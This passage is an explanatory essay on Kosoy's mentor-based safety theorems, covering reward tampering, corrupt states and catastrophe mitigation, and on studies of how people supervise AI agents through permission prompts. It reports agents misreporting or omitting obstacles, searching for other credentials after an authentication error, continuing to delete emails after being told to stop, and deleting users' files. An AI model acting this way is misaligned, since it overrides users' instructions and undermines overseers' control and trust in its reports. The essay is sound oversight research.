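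Kosoy restated this as a problem about hidden thoughts. A person's next action depends on their state of mind as well as on what they have observed. A theorist can ignore the state of mind because past observations and actions determine how likely each state is, but nobody could calculate those probabilities in practice. So even an agent that behaved exactly like its mentor would cause problems. Suppose the mentor would spend a week working out how much fuel a reactor core can hold and then start loading it. A perfect imitator would work out the limit internally and start loading. If it then handed over control, the mentor would have a partly loaded core and not know the limit.

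Her remedy was a "diary" in which the mentor writes down as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary counts as part of the environment, so an agent that learns from the mentor also learns to write diary entries. She suggested building in the assumption that these entries are "cheap talk", with no side effects on the world.

The commenter replied that this covered only part of the problem, because the agent also changes the world. If the agent is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the mentor doesn't understand how reactors work, there is no reason to expect the mentor to act sanely halfway through. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but that would be essentially the same as requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted this description, but was interested that nobody would have to add transparency by a separate technique. A mentor would not build a reactor without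 seeing an explanation of reactors, so the agent would not do so either.

The theorem doesn't apply to a mentor who would mishandle a half-built reactor, so the reactor example does not refute it. The example does show that we cannot establish sanity by looking at how someone behaves when left alone. An agent running Kosoy's algorithm could get a long way into the project by steps that each pass its test, since the mentor might well pour concrete, order pipes or install a pump. It would ask the mentor only when it reached a step the mentor might never take. By then, stopping may also be unsafe, because a reactor that has been running keeps producing heat after shutdown and someone has to keep cooling it.

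Kosoy's reply changes what counts as a state. Once the diary is part of the world, a core with an explanation beside it is a different state from a core without one. If the mentor never loads fuel without an explanation, the agent won't either, unless it has discarded the true hypothesis. To this extent, she is right that transparency follows from the mentor's habits.

The mentor must also stay safe after reading whatever the diary contains, which is harder. Suppose an entry gives a plausible but wrong figure for the fuel limit. Writing it loses no long-run value, because the mentor could still check the figure, so a sane mentor or the agent might write such an entry. A mentor who then trusts the figure and overloads the core is not sane in that state. The cheap-talk assumption doesn't help here, since an explanation is useful only if it affects what the mentor does. With the diary, the mentor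 no longer needs to understand reactors, but must be able to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. This amounts to judging proposals, which can be much harder than refraining from dangerous actions. Kosoy offered the diary as an idea she hoped someone could turn into a formal analysis.

Kosoy and the commenter also disagreed about why humanity has avoided irreversible disasters so far. Kosoy speculated that the main reason is a favourable environment, in which a single person or small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap. The commenter thought people avoid traps by thinking, and cited nuclear deterrence and the response to ozone-damaging CFCs. If Kosoy is even partly right, people's good record is weak evidence that they would make safe mentors, since they have been safe partly because they had little power, and a capable agent would give them more. She said her hypothesis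 was not encouraging about the risks from AI.

### Corrupt states

Kosoy's 2017 post that introduced the sane mentor also allows for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor and the reward signal stop being reliable. For example, suppose the delivery robot can access the computer that stores its points and award itself more. These extra points might be a legitimate part of its reward (the "bonus" hypothesis) or worthless (the "tampering" hypothesis). The robot would see the same numbers on the screen in both cases, so it can never learn from its rewards which hypothesis is true.

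*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an algorithm can find the states with false rewards if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", meaning roughly that the false rewards differ sharply from those of similar states. Any common learning algorithm can then find the optimal policy. This could work for a faulty sensor, but an agent that alters its own score might produce smooth false rewards.

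Kosoy's agent does not have to recognise corruption at all. It relies on the mentor to stay away from it. The world must start in an uncorrupt state. In every uncorrupt state the mentor must be sane, and two further conditions must hold:

- No action the mentor might take can lead to a corrupt state, however unlucky the outcome.
- Some very nearly optimal action is certain to keep the world uncorrupt.

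The hypotheses must also assign the same rewards in any state they agree is uncorrupt. They may disagree about the robot's extra points because that state is corrupt under "tampering".

Under "tampering", the mentor never touches the computer, so the robot has to ask before doing so. Under "bonus", awarding the points is the best action, and a sane mentor would sometimes do it. The mentor's repeated refusals are therefore evidence against "bonus" that the points can't provide, and they lead the robot to discard it, as in the canal example.

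In the proof, Kosoy replaces all corrupt states with a single state that gives no reward and that nobody can leave. Corruption then becomes an ordinary trap, the mentor is sane in every state, and the main theorem applies with the same bound of order (1−γ)^(1/4). The condition on nearly optimal actions ensures that this replacement hardly changes the optimal value. Without this condition, the agent could avoid corruption and still have high regret, for example if the only way to make a valuable discovery involved changing the mentor's mind in a way that counted as corruption.

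The first condition is very strong, because it covers every outcome with positive probability. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that a forged email misleads the mentor, whatever anyone does, then every action can lead to a corrupt state and no mentor meets the condition. The condition also assumes a sharp boundary between uncorrupt and corrupt states. A mentor who gradually comes to accept shorter and vaguer reports never takes a step that obviously crosses it. In another discussion, Kosoy agreed that the model is "extremely simplified" if corruption is a matter of degree and the mentor avoids most but not all of it.

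*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier design in which the agent has no reward signal to tamper with. Only the mentor knows the environment and the reward function. The agent could still tamper with the mentor's judgement, and it depends on that judgement more than it would if it had a reward signal.

### When the danger is already there

Suppose a dam may burst on any day until somebody repairs it. Each day of delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so delay is an unsafe action by Kosoy's original definition. A sane mentor would have to repair the dam immediately by the best possible method, and would hardly need an agent. Kosoy's example of such a danger is an AI with harmful goals. She wanted a guarantee for an agent that can avert catastrophes its mentor cannot.

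*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* provides one by dividing the world's states into three kinds. In dangerous states, a catastrophe is impending. In safe states, there is no further threat. Corrupt states are defined as before. The word "safe" is misleading, because a world already ruined can count as safe if it cannot get any worse.

A mitigation policy never leaves the safe states once it reaches them, and never goes from a dangerous state to a corrupt one. A "proper" mitigation policy also eventually reaches a safe state with probability 1, and its mitigation time τ̄ is the average number of steps this takes.

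The theorem allows for bad luck and bad decisions only in dangerous states. At each step in such a state, the world behaves like a calmer version of itself with probability 1−δ, and anything may happen with probability δ. The mentor likewise follows a well-behaved policy with probability 1−δ and may otherwise do anything. Delay loses no long-run value in the calmer world, so the well-behaved policy may include any amount of it. In the real world, a mentor who delays loses value at a rate of about δ per step, which Kosoy calls "leaking".

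Write α for 1−γ, so that the horizon is 1/α steps. The agent's normalised regret against the optimal policy is then at most of order

max(δ/α, 1) · (τ̄α)^(1/4) + τ̄δ.

If catastrophes would strike many times within one horizon and mitigation takes only a small part of it, this simplifies to

δ · τ̄^(1/4) · α^(−3/4).

The factor (τ̄α)^(1/4) is the usual loss from learning, which the proof converts into a risk of catastrophe. Kosoy imagines a calm world where the reward is at most 1/2 per step until the agent reaches safety and 1 per step afterwards. If the agent's normalised regret there is ρ, its average delay in reaching safety is of order ρ/α steps. In the real world, the probability of catastrophe is about δ for each step of delay, so the delay adds a risk of order δρ/α. The remaining term, τ̄δ, is of the same order as the risk that even an optimal agent faces while carrying out the mitigation.

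Unlike the earlier theorem, this one gives a weaker guarantee as the horizon grows if the danger stays the same. The simplified bound contains α^(−3/4), so it rises with the horizon. With all constants set to 1 for illustration, a mitigation time of 16 steps and a horizon of 10¹² steps, the bound is 1% if a catastrophe happens on average once in 2 × 10¹¹ steps, or about once in 6,300 years at one step per second. If a catastrophe happens about once a century, the bound is 63%, and with a horizon 16 times longer it exceeds 1 and is useless. Kosoy therefore takes the limit over a series of different worlds, in which the dangers get rarer as the horizon gets longer.

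### The secret code

Kosoy's example of such a series resembles a lock with a secret code of n binary digits. At each step, someone can add a 0, add a 1 or delete the last digit, each with a probability δ of catastrophe. They can also submit the code, which ends the danger forever if the code is right and causes the catastrophe if it is wrong. Every step gives a reward of 1 until the catastrophe and 0 after it. The agent has N hypotheses, each with its own code.

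The mentor adds and deletes digits at random but can usually tell whether a complete code is right. They submit the right code with probability ε and otherwise delete a digit, and they submit a wrong code only with probability δ.

Kosoy sets δ to the order of n⁻⁵ and the horizon to the order of n⁶. Taking these values exactly for a 30-digit code, a catastrophe strikes on average once in 24.3 million steps, within a horizon of 729 million. The probabilities of catastrophe are then as follows, with the constant in the agent's bound set to 1:

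| Who acts | As n grows | At n = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal agent | Of order n⁻⁴ | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Learning agent with the mentor | At most of order n^(−1/4) | Bound of 43% |
| Mentor alone | Approaches 1 | Over 99% |

The mentor almost always fails because there are over a billion 30-digit codes, and a random search reaches a complete code at most about six million times on average before the catastrophe, often repeating one it has already reached. According to the theorem, the agent almost surely succeeds in the limit. But n^(−1/4) shrinks so slowly that, with a constant of 1, it falls to 1% only when the code has 100 million digits.

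A real agent could do much better than the bound. Suppose it has ten candidate codes and ε is 0.1. It can enter each candidate in turn and ask the mentor what to do. After each refusal it re-enters the last digit, and after 100 refusals it gives up on that candidate. Even if the right code comes last, this takes about 2,600 steps. The agent fails less than 0.02% of the time, allowing for the mentor's mistakes and the chance of giving up on the right code.

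The agent succeeds because it has a list of ten candidates, while the mentor has to search among a billion. In Kosoy's example, N stays fixed however long the code gets. An agent that considered every possible code would face much the same dangerous search as the mentor. The example shows that an agent can combine its own short list of remedies with a mentor's ability to recognise the right one. The theorem does not cover how the agent gets such a list. Kosoy says the result extends to a countable list of hypotheses, but the regret bound then depends on how much prior probability the agent gave to the true one.

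### What the mentor must still be able to do

Kosoy compares the code to a plan that the mentor may approve or reject, as in Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents. The mentor need not be able to devise the plan. But approving a bad plan is one of the mistakes that δ covers, and at n = 30 the mentor may make it only once in 24.3 million times. If a mentor approved one bad plan in a hundred, δ would have to be at least 0.01 and the bound would be useless at any horizon. The theorem relaxes the original requirement of zero mistakes, but only to a rate about as low as that of the catastrophe.

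In general, the mentor still has to meet these conditions:

- In every safe or dangerous state, the mentor takes the best next action with a probability of roughly ε or more.
- In dangerous states, except with probability δ per step, the mentor does nothing that leads to corruption or spoils the prospect of reaching a good safe state.
- In safe states, the mentor never takes an action that loses long-run value or leads out of safety.

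The first condition may be the hardest to meet for a danger beyond the mentor's understanding. Someone who knows nothing about dams might choose the right repair with positive probability if each step has only a few options, as when adding digits to a code. If the options are thousands of engineering designs, ε could be tiny, and ε is fixed in the theorem.

Kosoy considers the last condition reasonably realistic. She takes it to mean roughly that the agent can find some way to "rearrange the universe" that the mentor would endorse, that destroys little of value, and that leaves no impending catastrophe the mentor could not handle. The agent might do this by creating other agents and destroying itself. If nothing the mentor does afterwards has any effect, the mentor is trivially safe. This makes the condition easier to satisfy, but safety then depends more on the mentor's endorsement, and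 a mentor who cannot judge a plan for a reactor is unlikely to be a better judge of a plan to rearrange the universe.

Kosoy has continued to look for other ways to use what people know. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 update, describes a hypothetical protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, meant to learn a user's values and act on them. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* mentions a "timeline-based" version of delegation that uses the human as an oracle for expected utility. The human would then have to estimate how well things will turn out, and that estimate could be badly wrong for a reactor they don't understand.

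## How well people supervise AI agents in practice

The theorems assume overseers with certain abilities, and recent studies have measured what people do when they supervise AI agents. These agents are language models that can run commands, edit files, send messages or operate a web browser. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, where the agent shows the user its next action and continues only if the user approves. This makes the user a blocking overseer, who has to judge every proposed action. Most of the evidence is about this requirement, which is the most demanding of the four on overseers.

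### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that oversight is poor, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, so many users had stopped checking at all.

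To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

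Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful than they were. Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

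Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts used plain language. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent about 8 seconds on each and approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

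Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. Unrequested actions are not necessarily catastrophic; the one participants approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

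These results are direct evidence against the premise that an overseer who can block actions will stop every catastrophic one. The researchers who oversaw the Atari agents in 2017 did much better, but they were watching a slowed-down game for one known outcome. The results provide little evidence about whether people would make safe mentors, because someone who approves a command that wipes a database might never type it themselves.

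Kosoy, like Plaut and colleagues, assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed. The falling rejection rate is relevant to this assumption because the testers' answers depended on how many prompts they had already seen. If people who choose actions tire in the same way, they violate the assumption, unless the state includes their fatigue.

Users describe such a decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

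### Harm that the prompt does not show

Even an attentive supervisor can't judge an action well if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

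Sometimes the danger comes from an agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

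Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
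| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two interfaces is uncertain, and the analysis was exploratory. Reviewers using either of these interfaces approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

The person in this study lacked information that the agent had, whereas in the plant example the mentor could see a pressure gauge that the agent could not. This does not violate the theorems' assumption of full observability, because the person's choices depend only on things the agent can observe. But Kosoy's theorem requires the mentor to be safe in every state, and a mentor who sees so little is less likely to meet that requirement.

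The error rates also matter for Kosoy's theorem on averting existing dangers, in which the mentor has to recognise the right plan. In her example with a 30-digit code, the mentor must approve a wrong code no more than about once in 24.3 million times. With the best interface in this study, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. Experts judging a familiar kind of plan would surely do better, but their error rate would have to be millions of times lower.

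### Accepting finished work and the agent's account of it

Other studies look at how people check work an agent has already done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

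Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The agent also made some errors that the checks revealed. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after such a failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a visible failure seems to make people more careful only briefly.

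The study is relevant to the assumption that a mentor stays safe in states the agent has created. A mentor who takes over a half-finished project may build on a flaw they haven't noticed, and the study's participants were usually confident when they had missed one. However, the defects were ordinary bugs, so the study does not measure how often people miss catastrophes.

People also rely on what the agent reports. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that three items were in a shopping cart. The participant read this and believed it, although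 the cart in the browser had gained only two.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

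An omission is harder to spot than a false statement because it leaves no claim to check. This is a problem for Kosoy's diary idea, which relies on the mentor to judge the agent's explanations. Anthropic avoids part of the problem in auto mode, which gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's messages.

### When the agent has already acted

An overseer can also judge correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction to stop was only text for the model to read, and nothing prevented the deletions. The incident contradicts the theorems' assumption that a blocked action doesn't happen and that the mentor really has control after the agent hands over.

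In July 2026, users of Codex reported that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and in one case a production database. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the agent had tried to create a temporary home directory by changing the setting that holds the directory's location, and sometimes deleted the user's actual home directory. Most of the incidents happened when users had given the agent full access without isolating it from the rest of the computer, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well people judge individual actions.

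Many experienced users choose to supervise less closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

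Developers also supervise agents before the work begins. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance and planned work with their agents, as well as monitoring and reviewing it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they think harder about plans, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

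Stepping in late works for reversible mistakes but is useless after the few actions that would be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

### Choosing an action instead of approving one

There is much less evidence about people in the mentor's role. One study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), comes close because it compares overseeing an agent with acting alone. Participants did eight tasks by themselves and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, all on websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

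This complicates the idea that avoiding harm is easier than recognising it. The pharmacist who prescribes only familiar combinations avoids harm by habit, but a manipulative website exploits people's habits. On such a site, a person may be worse at acting alone as a mentor than at overseeing an agent. The study did not test irreversible harm, so we cannot tell from it whether people meet Kosoy's safety condition.

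The theorems also allow requests for help to become rare, which can make it harder for the human to help well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an "irony of automation" in which people are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where their help matters most. At one step per second, the earlier rough figures for a million steps imply that Kosoy's agent would ask for help about once every nine hours on average, and Plaut and colleagues' agent about once every half minute. Someone who answers every half minute may tire, as the testers did, while someone who answers every nine hours has to understand a situation they have not been following. Choosing an action may keep a person more alert than clicking "approve", but none of these studies tested that.

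### Whether agents ask when they should

A mentor can help only if the agent asks. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 11% of cases it was to get approval before taking an action.

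Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Another limitation is that a Claude model did the classifying. More importantly for the theorems, complex tasks are not necessarily unfamiliar or irreversible, and the analysis did not measure whether the agent asked before irreversible actions.

Some incidents show agents going ahead when they should have asked. In one from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and searched the computer for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. In OpenAI's tests, the model had sometimes continued without asking for permission and given inaccurate accounts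 of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers states that the model may wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions.

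That resembles the theorems' rules for asking, but it works only if the agent knows that an action is irreversible. The agent that deleted home directories was trying to create a temporary one, so an instruction to ask before destructive actions might not have stopped it. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when an action is unfamiliar, and Kosoy's asks when one of its hypotheses rules the action out, so neither has to be sure that the action is dangerous. The commercial agents in these reports ask because of their training and instructions, so the theorems' guarantees do not cover them, and their failures to ask do not contradict the theorems.
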